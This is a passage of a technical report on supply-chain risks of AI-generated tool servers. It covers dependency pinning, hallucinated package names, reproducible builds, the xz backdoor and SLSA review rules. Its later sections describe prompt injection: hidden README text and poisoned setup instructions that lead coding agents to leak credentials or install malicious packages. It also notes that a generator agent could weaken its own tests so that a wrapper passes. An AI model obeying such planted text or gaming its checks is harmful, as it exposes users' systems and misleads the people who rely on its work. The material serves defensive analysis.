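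A generator that keeps old dependency pins from an abandoned research project also keeps any vulnerabilities in those versions. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 PyPI packages and found 4,655 whose requirements guarantee a dependency with a known vulnerability, and another 141,044 whose requirements allow one.

The wrapper then adds its own packages. These include the MCP developer kit, which a mathematics library would not normally list as a dependency, and perhaps others, such as Biopython for the ESM server. An upstream lock file does not cover these packages, and adding them may force the installer to change versions that the file had fixed. Dependency and environment problems also caused most of ToolRosella's first-pass failures, and an agent repairing such a failure has an obvious reason to try a different version.

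Someone could write a new lock file from the environment in which the wrapper finally passed its test. Without one, installing the server a week later may bring in packages that the test never used.

Sharma and colleagues measured which dependency versions coding agents choose by giving two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning dependencies. In runs that used the expected package, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version 29% of the time, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 39% of the time. The results varied greatly between ecosystems. Both agents used an outdated tag in every GitHub Actions task, apparently from memory, but neither declared an outdated version in any Python or npm task, usually because they used commands that look up the newest release.

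A generator that uses a current model to write Python wrappers would therefore probably add up-to-date packages. However, the study counts an open range such as `>=2.31.0` as up to date, and open ranges let new code into Corelight's server.

The upstream owner may also influence the choice through setup instructions, which generators read. Sharma and colleagues describe experiments in which Bagmar and Saraf edited a project's setup instructions and got coding agents to install packages with misspelled names or known vulnerabilities, or to use an untrusted registry. A check on installation commands caught 10 of the 11 attack scenarios.

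### Packages that exist only in a model's answer

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions, then checked the packages they mentioned against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model answered. Commercial models averaged 5.2% in a 2024 study, so newer models have improved little. Every model did worse in Python, the language of Code2MCP's wrappers, than in JavaScript.

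All five models produced the same 104 nonexistent package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Just over half of these names differed from a real package's name by a single character.

Few people seem to be registering the names that models invent. Of 2,282 such names, 25 (about 1%) were registered within roughly six months, and one of those had contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, some of which may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

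These models answered without access to a registry. A generator that installs packages can correct its mistake when an unregistered name makes the installation fail. Once an attacker has registered the name, though, the installation succeeds and no longer reveals the mistake.

Checking that a package exists is not enough. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the invented Python names their detector flagged were already registered as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Models also do not reliably object when someone else supplies a false name. In one example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user asked for help with an npm package that did not exist, and 16 of 17 models went along with it.

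OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes more than 700 malicious npm packages that one attacker released within 48 hours. It says the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated, but offers no evidence that a model ever suggested them.

There is better evidence that agents choose malicious packages that really exist. ReversingLabs investigated a campaign, which it links to North Korea, that published packages with detailed documentation that seemed designed to appeal to coding agents. In February 2026, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus added one of these packages to a cryptocurrency trading project. The package contained no malicious code, but one of its dependencies stole passwords and wallet keys. When npm removed an earlier malicious dependency, the attackers republished its code under a new name the same day, then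 made the clean-looking package depend on it.

### A pin repeats a decision

Pinning makes a decision about which code to install repeatable, but somebody still has to make that decision. If the trading project had written a lock file after that commit, the file would have recorded the malicious dependency with its correct version and hash. Every later installation would then have verified and installed the same malware for as long as npm supplied it. Likewise, a user who had pinned dforge-mcp at 0.2.21 would have stayed on the malicious release after the clean one came out.

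In Docker's catalogue, the pin ensures that users get the commit that reviewers approved. If a generator instead freezes whichever environment passed its test, the lock file shows only that the server started with those packages.

Even so, a lock file is useful after an attack because it shows whether the server used the malicious release. The configuration alone could not have shown this on Corelight's workstation, because it stayed the same through all 15 sets of dependencies.

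### Freezing or updating promptly

Attacks on popular packages are often brief, which is a reason to freeze dependency versions. Google reports that in March 2026, malicious versions of axios, an npm package with over 100 million weekly downloads, were gone from the registry within three hours. Anyone who installed nothing new during those hours was safe. Narrow version ranges give little protection. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out that attackers in other npm incidents released malware as small patches, which even a range like `~1.2.3` would accept.

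However, known vulnerabilities accumulate in old code. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. Their tool, YUL, only lets a coding agent declare the newest release or a version range that includes it. When agents first chose an outdated version, they ended up on the newest one in 93% of Opus runs and 96% of DeepSeek runs. But when an attacker publishes a malicious release, it becomes the newest one, so a rule like YUL's could have steered agents towards the malware during the axios attack.

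People who pin their dependencies also tend not to update them. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined how quickly Java projects adopted releases that fixed vulnerabilities. The median delay was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of using Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, and 10.4 days for projects that had set it up to propose every new version. Well-maintained projects are more likely to use Dependabot, so the tool probably does not explain the whole difference.

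One compromise is to wait until a release reaches a certain age before adopting it. Dependabot has supported this since July 2025, and npm and uv offer similar settings. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found 135 early adopters of Dependabot's setting among 1,462 popular projects. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. The study did not measure whether the delay prevented attacks.

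A seven-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of axios, but not event-stream 3.3.6, which stayed on npm for eleven weeks. He et al. cite a 2020 study in which malicious packages remained available for an average of 209 days. Waiting works best for popular packages, because other users are likely to notice the malware first. An obscure dependency of an obscure repository may have no other users.

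For a generated server, the choice depends mainly on how long somebody will use it. Freezing is better for a server needed for an afternoon, since its packages have little time to age. A waiting period reduces the risk of freezing a malicious release from that morning. A server that holds credentials for months needs somebody to update its lock file. Maintainers do this for ordinary software, but a generated server may not have a maintainer, and its user may not know that the lock file exists.

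## Reproducible builds when a language model writes the code

A lock file fixes which packages a server uses, but it cannot show that a finished package came from the source code its publisher points to. If a build gives the same output every time, anyone can check this by rebuilding the source and comparing the result with the published package. A generated tool server is made in two steps. The model writes the wrapper, and then a build tool turns it into a package. The second step is much easier to repeat, and a successful repeat proves something different for each step.

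### Four properties that sound alike

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the output. The software's distributors decide which details of the environment matter, such as the compiler version or the language setting.

| Property | What it means | What it leaves open |
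|---|---|---|
| Repeatable process | The same steps run each time | Whether the output is the same |
| Hermetic build | The build can use only inputs declared beforehand, usually because it has no network access | Whether the tools turn those inputs into the same output each time |
| Reproducible build | The same inputs always give identical output | Whether anybody has checked |
| Verified reproducible build | Independent parties have repeated the build and got identical output | Whether the source code is safe |

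A hermetic build is not always reproducible. For example, its compiler may write the current time into the program. Similar problems can arise with Nix, a package manager that fixes the source, tools and dependencies of each build. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) notes that Nix can recreate a build environment exactly, but tools running in it may still produce different files.

Code2MCP is a repeatable process. Its seven agents run in the same order every time, but nothing in that order guarantees the same wrapper.

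### What a matching hash proves

To verify a package, a rebuilder obtains the source code, recreates the build environment, runs the build and compares the hash of the result with that of the published package. If the hashes match, the published package is what that source and those tools produce, so nobody added anything during the original build or replaced the package afterwards, unless the same thing happened to the rebuild.

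Rebuilding software from source and comparing the result with the released version exposes attacks like the one on SolarWinds, in which a clean repository yielded a compromised product. It could also have exposed the malicious TanStack releases, since SLSA notes that a clean rebuild would not match a poisoned one.

The rebuilders must be independent of each other. SLSA warns that if they all run the same build software and it has a flaw, one attacker can compromise all of them. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it compiles. Two people who use that compiler will get matching hashes even though both of their builds contain the backdoor.

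A mismatch between two builds is weaker evidence than a match, because most mismatches are harmless. They can arise because build tools record times and folder names, or because computers list files in different orders. The diffoscope program unpacks two packages and shows where they differ, but a person still has to work out why.

### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression program that many Linux systems depend on. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of its maintainer and the right to change its code, then released two versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, with a backdoor. On affected systems it let the attacker run commands through ssh, the usual program for logging in to remote computers. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, announced the discovery on 29 March 2024. He had noticed that ssh logins were using an unusual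 amount of processing power.

The attacker split the xz backdoor between two places. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The altered build instructions that extracted and activated it were only in the release archive, a bundle of source files that the maintainer prepares and uploads separately. Many Linux distributions built xz from that archive, so they got both parts. Building xz from the repository produced a program without the backdoor, even though the repository contained most of the malicious material.

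What a rebuild could have shown therefore depends on what the rebuilder started from.

| Comparison | Result for the malicious versions |
|---|---|
| Two builds from the release archive | They match, and both can contain the backdoor |
| Two builds from the repository | They match, and the hidden code stays inactive |
| The files in the archive against those in the repository | They differ, but so do the files of many honest projects |
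| A build from the archive against a build from the repository | They should differ wherever the backdoor activates |

Comparing the files in an archive with those in its repository produces too many false alarms, because maintainers often add generated files, such as manuals and setup scripts, to the archive. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) describes checking these differences as "hard and boring work for humans". The PostgreSQL database project instead made its archive reproducible, so that anyone can recreate it from the repository. This works well, but each project has to do it for itself.

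Malka proposes the last comparison in the table for NixOS, a Linux distribution based on Nix. Harmless extra files should not affect the finished program, so if the two builds differ, somebody should investigate. The comparison is practical for xz because xz builds reproducibly. However, the malicious instructions first checked for a suitable system and might have left the program unchanged on any other, so the comparison would have had to run on the kind of system the attacker was targeting.

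A rebuild from the repository would not have shown that the disguised test files were malicious. If the attacker had also committed the altered build instructions, both builds would have contained the backdoor and the rebuild would have revealed nothing.

A generator that copies a project from GitHub doesn't use the release archive, and avoiding the archive would have helped in this case. The project's dependencies still come from registries, though, and the published packages can differ from the code in their repositories, as flatmap-stream did.

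### How many packages can be reproduced

Debian, a large Linux distribution, shows how much work reproducibility takes. In its first mass test, in September 2013, 24% of its packages were reproducible. After a decade of small corrections to individual packages, about 96% are today, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). Debian also controls the machines that build its packages, whereas npm and PyPI accept finished files from anyone.

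The same article describes a 2025 study in which Benedetti and colleagues tested 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems. They built each package repeatedly while changing the time, time zone, file order and other conditions. All the npm and Cargo packages were reproducible, compared with 12.2% on PyPI, 2.1% on Maven (a Java registry) and none on RubyGems. Most failures came from timestamps in the package file. After they fixed the timestamps and made small changes to the packaging tools, PyPI rose to 98% and RubyGems to 99.9%. In the Nix package collection, which already controls many of these conditions, 98.28% of Python packages were reproducible in April 2023, according to *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025).

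These high figures describe builds where the tester already has the right source and instructions. An outsider who starts from a published package has to find them first. To measure how often this works, Solarin and colleagues took the newest release of 34,005 packages, used only public information to find the source commit and build tools, and rebuilt each package. They accepted differences in timestamps and in a short list of files that do not run. The table gives their results for packages without provenance. The last column is the product of the other two.

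| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Matches among completed rebuilds | Matches among all packages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

npm went from first place in the controlled test to last place here. The true shares are lower still, because the sample left out packages with no link to a public repository.

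Rebuilds matched more often for packages with provenance. On npm, for example, 73.2% of completed rebuilds of these packages matched. But when Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages without using the commit listed in the provenance, the match rate fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, so most of the advantage came from the way these projects build their software.

An investigation of 134 packages whose rebuilds did not match exactly found that the most common cause was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, one Python package had used version 3.2.3 of the Cython compiler, but the rebuild used 3.2.6 because the project had not pinned the version. In 11 cases, the rebuild had started from the wrong commit. Some release workflows change the source and commit the change before publishing, while the provenance lists the commit that started the workflow.

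### Google's OSS Rebuild

Google announced OSS Rebuild in July 2025 to rebuild and check published packages for users. It infers how to build a package from its published information, rebuilds it in a container, and compares the result with the published package after removing harmless differences such as timestamps. If they match, it publishes signed provenance. SLSA allows provenance to come from a later rebuild, so the service can supply it for packages whose maintainers never published any. At launch it covered thousands of packages on PyPI, npm and Crates.io.

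Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with their own tool on 600 widely used packages, half of which OSS Rebuild already covered. OSS Rebuild verified 158 packages, and their tool verified 331. OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it already covered, verifying 46% compared with their tool's 39%, because its build instructions are tailored to individual packages. It verified none of the popular Rust packages outside its coverage.

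Rebuilding services are even less likely to cover a newly generated tool server than these packages, since hardly anyone uses it. They are more useful for the server's popular dependencies. If a service's rebuild of SymPy matched the package on PyPI, a user would have good reason to think the package corresponds to SymPy's public source.

### Why two runs can give different wrappers

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. The software running the model then chooses one, and a setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it picks at random according to the model's probabilities. *Code2MCP* used temperature 1 for all its models, so two runs on the same commit can differ in their tools, names or code.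 The repair loop can increase these differences, because a wrapper that fails in a different way gets a different correction.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness, but the output can still vary. Computers round decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Model providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

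The AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It gave an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. It then changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. Less than a month later, SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, gained a similar mode, which can also repeat the same random choices so that runs above temperature 0 are reproducible.

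Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can therefore make its output repeatable. Code2MCP's users cannot do this with gpt-4o, because OpenAI runs the model and controls the batches. Code2MCP specified a dated version, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which protects against an unannounced switch to a newer one. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the run once the company stops offering that version.

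Repeating a build exactly would also require saved copies of the model's other inputs. Code2MCP may fetch a summary of the repository from DeepWiki, which can change between runs even if the repository doesn't. Error messages from the tests depend on the installed packages.

### Regenerating a wrapper or rebuilding its package

For a generated server, the claim that anybody can rerun the generator and get an identical wrapper can be confused with the claim that anybody can build an identical package from the saved wrapper.

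Rebuilding a package from saved model output is ordinary practice. A developer can commit the generated files to a repository, pin the build tools and package the files with a tool such as hatchling, which often reproduced Python packages exactly in Solarin and colleagues' tests. Code2MCP's wrappers are fairly easy to reproduce because they are plain Python and don't need compiling, a common obstacle to reproducibility. The saved wrapper serves as the source code, so a matching hash shows that the package contains that wrapper and nothing else, even though the model might write something different next time.

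A reproducible build is most useful when a reviewer has read the saved wrapper code, because users can then confirm that they are installing that same code. Without a review, they can confirm only that they have the same unread code as everyone else.

If the generator's output were exactly reproducible, regenerating a wrapper would show whether this generator, with this model and these inputs, produces that wrapper. A mismatch would expose an operator or intruder who had edited the wrapper and passed it off as the generator's work. Ordinary rebuilding cannot detect this tampering because it starts from the edited wrapper.

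Reproducing a build does not show that the generated code is safe or correct. If a hostile README misled the model into writing a dangerous tool, a faithful repeat with the same README would produce the same tool. The ESM server's `analyze_sequence` tool, which never calls ESM, would also come out the same way every time. Rebuilders who share a model are independent only in the machines they use. If somebody had tampered with the model, they would all get the same harmful wrapper and their results would match perfectly, as with Thompson's compiler.

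Predictability could even help an attacker. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) points out that when every user has the same program, an attacker can refine an attack on their own copy first. The owner of a hostile repository could likewise run it through a perfectly repeatable generator and know in advance what other users would get.

A weaker test would check whether two different wrappers behave the same way. Solarin and colleagues considered this comparison for ordinary packages but left it out of their study because the necessary analysis may be incomplete or unsound. Generated wrappers are even harder to compare, because two honest runs may produce wrappers with different tools, and then there is no single behaviour that both should share.

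### Builds attested by secure hardware

Hugenroth and colleagues propose a way to check a build without repeating it. Their system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to alter. The processor or other special hardware can sign a statement about what is running there. A build takes four steps:

1. The protected environment starts from a public disk image, and the hardware records the image's hash.
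2. A small program in the environment records the hash of the source code before any of the project's own code runs.
3. The build runs in a sandbox, a restricted space from which it cannot change that record.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of the image, the source and the finished package, and the system adds the statement to a public log.

The method does not require a build to give the same output twice, so it suits a generator better than repeating the build does. The researchers built five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible, along with large projects including the Linux kernel, without changing their source code. Starting the environment took about 42 seconds. The builds themselves took 14% longer in total than on an ordinary server, or 62% longer with a stricter sandbox. This delay is small for a program that takes an hour to compile, and is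 probably also acceptable for a generator that already needs several minutes.

Users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Researchers have broken the protections of some of these products, including AMD's. Manufacturers usually fix such flaws. The signed statement includes the version of the hardware's internal software, so users can reject packages built on a version with a known flaw. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores a cryptographic alternative, in which whoever compiles a program also produces a proof that a particular compiler made it from particular source code.

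Users also need to know what the disk image's hash represents. Somebody has to build the image from public source and confirm that the hashes match, so the method still depends on a reproducible build at this step. Arko and Asad, whose company develops a similar system called Kettle, publish the image's source for this purpose. *Attestable Audit* (2026) requires the software that performs the build to be open source and reproducible, or at least available for inspection in its finished form.

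Few existing projects that use secure hardware would meet the stricter requirement. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 of them. Only 27 provided both source code and a reference result, and the researchers could reproduce 10, three of them only with information the developers had not made public. For the other 91%, the hardware may correctly report a hash that no outsider can connect to source code. Ten of the 12 developers interviewed did not treat reproducibility as a priority.

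Hugenroth and colleagues believe their system would have prevented the xz attack or made it harder, because the attacker would have had to put the altered build instructions in the public repository. The system would not have detected that those instructions were malicious. Arko and Asad say Kettle has the same limit.

None of these researchers tested their systems on a generator. If Code2MCP ran in such an environment, the signed statement could cover the upstream commit and the finished wrapper, but gpt-4o would still run on OpenAI's computers. Hugenroth and colleagues' sandbox can keep a signed log of everything the build sends and receives. If that log were kept in a readable form, it could preserve the model's replies, but it would not prove which model wrote them.

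The sandbox matters more for a generator like Code2MCP than for most builds, because the generator runs upstream code that nobody has examined. Hugenroth and colleagues consider a sandbox essential, since hostile code in the protected environment could otherwise interfere with the records before the hardware signs them. Kettle gives each build its own protected machine, but a sandbox inside that machine was still only planned when Arko and Asad described Kettle in 2026.

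## Review of wrappers that no person wrote

Rebuilding a package, or attesting its build in secure hardware, can confirm that the package matches its source code. This is reassuring if a person wrote or at least read that code. SLSA defines source as an artifact "directly authored or reviewed by persons". The supply chain begins there, so SLSA doesn't trace provenance further back. A generated wrapper that somebody commits without reading looks like any other source code in a repository, but it doesn't meet this definition.

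### Source code or build output

A wrapper that nobody has read fits SLSA's definition of build output better than its definition of source. SLSA defines a build as any process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts, and a generator turns a repository and a model's replies into Python files. A file can be readable code and still not be source. In SLSA's example, a ZIP file of source code is a package because it is made from something else.

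Whether a wrapper is labeled source or build output determines how far back a verifier should look. The verifier should trace build output through the generator to the upstream repository, but it can stop at source, only because a person wrote or read it. When somebody commits a generated wrapper without anyone reading it, tracing stops at that file even though this reason doesn't hold.

Under SLSA's definition, a model-written wrapper becomes source as soon as a person reviews it. The review need not take long; for example, an experienced programmer can read the roughly 20 lines of the SymPy tool `solve_equation` in a few minutes.

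### What the Source Track requires

Under SLSA's *Source* requirements, the service that hosts the repository issues an attestation of the Source Track level that each revision meets.

| Source Level | Requirement | Can an unread wrapper qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control | Yes |
| 2 | The hosting service preserves the history and records who made each change, when, and under which controls | Yes, and the record identifies the account that committed the wrapper |
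| 3 | The hosting service enforces the project's own rules for its protected branches | Yes, unless those rules include review |
| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change to those branches | Only if the project exempts an automated account |

Projects at Level 3 and above can add their own rules. The examples in SLSA's *Source* include expert approval and automated tests for every revision. A user therefore learns little about review from Level 3 alone.

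At Level 4, a trusted person must be a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. If a trusted person uploads a change, another trusted person must review it, and if anyone else uploads it, two trusted persons must. Someone who converts a repository alone therefore cannot reach this level. Each approval applies to only one repository and branch, so copying SymPy's code into a new repository would not carry over the SymPy maintainers' reviews.

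Under SLSA, an organization may permanently exempt a trusted robot from review. SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation that the organization has authorized for specific purposes and whose identity and code no single person can influence. Its examples are Dependabot and tools that move code between repositories.

A generator's own code might meet this definition, but the definition does not cover a robot's inputs, and the owner of the upstream repository can influence what the generator writes by editing the README. This gap matters little for Dependabot, which usually just updates a version number, but it matters more for a generator, which contributes a whole program.

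SLSA's list of threats is stricter about robots. In one example, an attacker takes over a robot that generates a file and is allowed to submit it without review. SLSA's solution is to require review by two people, "ignoring the robot". It also recommends removing exceptions to review rules in general. These passages are hard to reconcile with a permanent exemption, but a project could apparently exempt its generator and still claim Level 4. Users who rely on that level should find out which robots the project exempts.

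Level 4 also cannot show that the reviewers read the code. SLSA does not currently address reviewers who approve blindly, are fooled by harmless-looking code, or collude. A level does not cover revisions made before the project adopted it.

### The compiler argument

People review source code but hardly ever the machine instructions that a compiler translates it into. A defender of generators could argue that people skip the instructions because somebody has reviewed the source code, and that nobody needs to review a wrapper either, since a generator is like a compiler that turns a repository into a tool server.

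This argument is reasonable when applied to generators that follow fixed rules, such as one that turns a formal description of a web service into code. They produce the same code from the same input, and their developers can correct a faulty rule once for everybody. The argument is much weaker when applied to Code2MCP.

The compiler argument shifts the need for review to the upstream code, which may not have been reviewed by anyone the operator trusts. Code2MCP accepts any GitHub repository, and ToolRosella may select one that the user has never heard of.

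Careful review of the upstream code may not be enough, because the wrapper uses that code in a new setting. `solve_equation` passes the agent's text directly to `sympify`, a SymPy function that turns text into a mathematical expression. SymPy's documentation warns that `sympify` evaluates its input as Python code and should not receive untrusted text. This is reasonable when mathematicians type their own equations, but an agent may have copied an equation from a web page or an email. SymPy leaves input checks to the caller, which here is the wrapper. *Code2MCP* instructs its generation agent to validate inputs, but the published tool contains no such check.

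A generator also differs from a compiler in that no rules define which wrapper it should produce from a repository. The rules of a programming language define what a program means, so anyone can demonstrate a bug in a compiler that departs from them. The ESM server's `analyze_sequence` tool never calls ESM, but it doesn't break any rule of translation.

Code2MCP's analysis agent uses documentation and comments to work out what each piece of code is for, so a changed comment can lead to a different wrapper, even though a compiler would ignore the change. Anyone reviewing an upstream project for use with such a generator would have to read its comments and README as carefully as its code.

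Many projects treat documentation as low-risk. In an example from SLSA, a project requires two-person review for everything except documentation, and an attacker evades review by naming a malicious program like a documentation file. When a generator writes the wrapper, documentation can be dangerous even if it contains no program.

### Repository text that steers agents

A language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in material the model will read, a technique called prompt injection. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites experiments in which text from outsiders on GitHub led coding agents from three companies to reveal credentials. In other experiments it cites, attempts to take control of AI code editors through altered instruction files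 succeeded up to 84% of the time.

Nakibly and Babo measured how often people on GitHub try to pass agents text that the website does not display. They searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, along with the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories. Someone who checks a README on the website may miss text that a generator reads from the raw file.

Researchers found hidden text addressed to AI in the READMEs of 107 repositories. These READMEs contained 4 attacks, and issues and pull requests contained another 43. Most of the other hidden text was intended to be harmless, such as notes that projects leave for their own agents.

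Hidden attacks therefore seem rare in popular repositories, but this only partly reassures users of generators. A README attack requires an owner willing to harm visitors, and owners of popular projects have a reputation to lose. The search also covered only hidden text, so it would have missed misleading statements in plain view.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No attack succeeded after they removed the hidden comments. A generator could easily remove such comments too, although this would not stop attacks in visible text.

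Some visible text is meant to steer agents. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a finding that 90.6% of repositories configured for AI coding tools include instruction files for agents. Paper2Agent and other generators built on general coding agents may read these files too.

Code that no attacker planted can also lead agents to write less secure code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. In one experiment, agents wrote 96 web applications in repositories that already contained other applications. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new ones that were both correct and secure was 3.4% lower on average than in repositories with no existing applications.

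In the other experiment, agents including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra filled in missing code that was critical to memory safety, using 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects. The share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. Warning the agents to be careful reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

The smaller effect probably applies better to Code2MCP's wrappers, because Python code rarely has the memory errors that the C and C++ tasks involved. Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks, but they note that an attacker who planted vulnerable code would use the same mechanism. The owner of an untrusted repository could do this, since they control all of its code.

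### Tests that the generator writes

In Code2MCP, the generation agent writes the wrapper and a basic test, and other agents help it repair the wrapper until the test passes or the attempts run out. SLSA's Source Track suggests tests as an extra rule that a project can enforce, but they do not replace the two reviewers at Level 4.

| Question about `solve_equation` | What a passing test shows |
|---|---|
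| Does the server start and respond? | Yes |
| Does the tool solve ordinary equations? | Yes, for those in the test |
| Are the answers correct? | Only if the test compares them with known answers |
| Is the tool safe with text from a stranger? | Nothing, unless the test includes hostile input |
| Does the description match the code? | Nothing |
| Does the tool do anything besides solve equations? | Nothing, if the test checks only the answer |

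Because one agent writes both the wrapper and the test, they can share a mistake. If a README describes a function wrongly, the wrapper may implement the wrong behaviour and the test may expect it. The published algorithm also does not rule out changing the tests after a failure, so the agent could in principle weaken a test instead of correcting the wrapper.

Code2MCP has a review agent, but it runs only after a test fails, so it doesn't review a server that passes on the first attempt. The agent's instructions divide failures into six groups, none of which concerns security. The groups cover problems such as imports, data types, file paths and timeouts.

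The developers used a more independent check in their evaluation. Before each conversion, they selected functions from the project's public documentation and required at least three of them to work when called automatically. This excludes servers that start but do nothing useful, but it doesn't test whether an attacker can misuse the functions. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that security flaws often occur in programs that work correctly, which makes them hard to find with functional tests.

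### Flaws in working code

Current models write working code much more reliably than secure code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes BaxBench, a benchmark in which researchers attacked web applications that models had written. The attacks succeeded on around half of the applications that worked correctly. In SusVibes, a benchmark based on real repositories, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure, even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

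The gap persists in more recent models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks in a study from October. The agents completed most of the tasks, but few of their solutions were secure. Taking more turns did not make their code more secure, and they almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. This is a bad sign for wrappers, because a library's documentation seldom specifies what an agent may do with it on someone else's behalf.

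These benchmarks focus on tasks where security matters, so their failure rates are probably higher than the rate for a typical mathematics tool. But `solve_equation` shows that even a simple tool can have a serious weakness if its input comes from strangers.

Published flaws in MCP servers are often of a kind that a wrapper could introduce. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 24 vulnerabilities, of which 11 were in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in developer kits. Two-thirds of the 24 were of three types:

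- command injection, in which part of an argument runs as a command (7 cases)
- path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the permitted folder (5)
- remote code execution, in which an outsider can run code of their choice (4)

These types made up most of the server flaws. One server, mcp-server-git, passed arguments to Git without checking them. A wrapper's main job is also to pass an agent's arguments to existing software.

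Another study, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers from public vulnerability records and the pages of 100 projects. Neither set of figures includes a separate rate for generated servers.

Collections like these can include only reported flaws, and people report flaws only in software they use. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) began with 13,555 repositories that implement an MCP server and kept only 470 (3.5%) after removing unpopular projects and those with no recently resolved issues. A newly generated server would almost certainly be among the 96.5% removed, and its flaws could remain unreported for as long as it runs.

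### Human review is often thin

Requiring review of generated wrappers may seem inconsistent when people often skip it for ordinary software. Review did not uncover the event-stream malware, for example.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined how public GitHub projects treat pull requests from coding agents. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for people's pull requests, which has stayed at about 14%.

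Much of this review is not independent. The developer who had started the agent was the only reviewer of 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for people's pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

Other studies disagree about how much review agents' pull requests get. Agarwal and colleagues found that these pull requests attract less discussion, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that those from four of five agents received more comments on average than people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests get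 no review.

All these figures come from projects where someone could review a pull request. A person who generates a server and connects it directly to an agent has no such reviewer, so independent review is probably much rarer for generated wrappers.

Human review is unreliable but can still be useful. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which people found the targeted weakness in 73.84% of samples, while CodeQL, an automated scanner, found it in 18.46%. Those people knew which weakness to look for, which ordinary reviewers usually don't. Popular packages also have many users who may notice something odd, as happened with event-stream. A generated server may have only one user, so a flaw missed in review is less likely to be found later.

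That user may also be too confident. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

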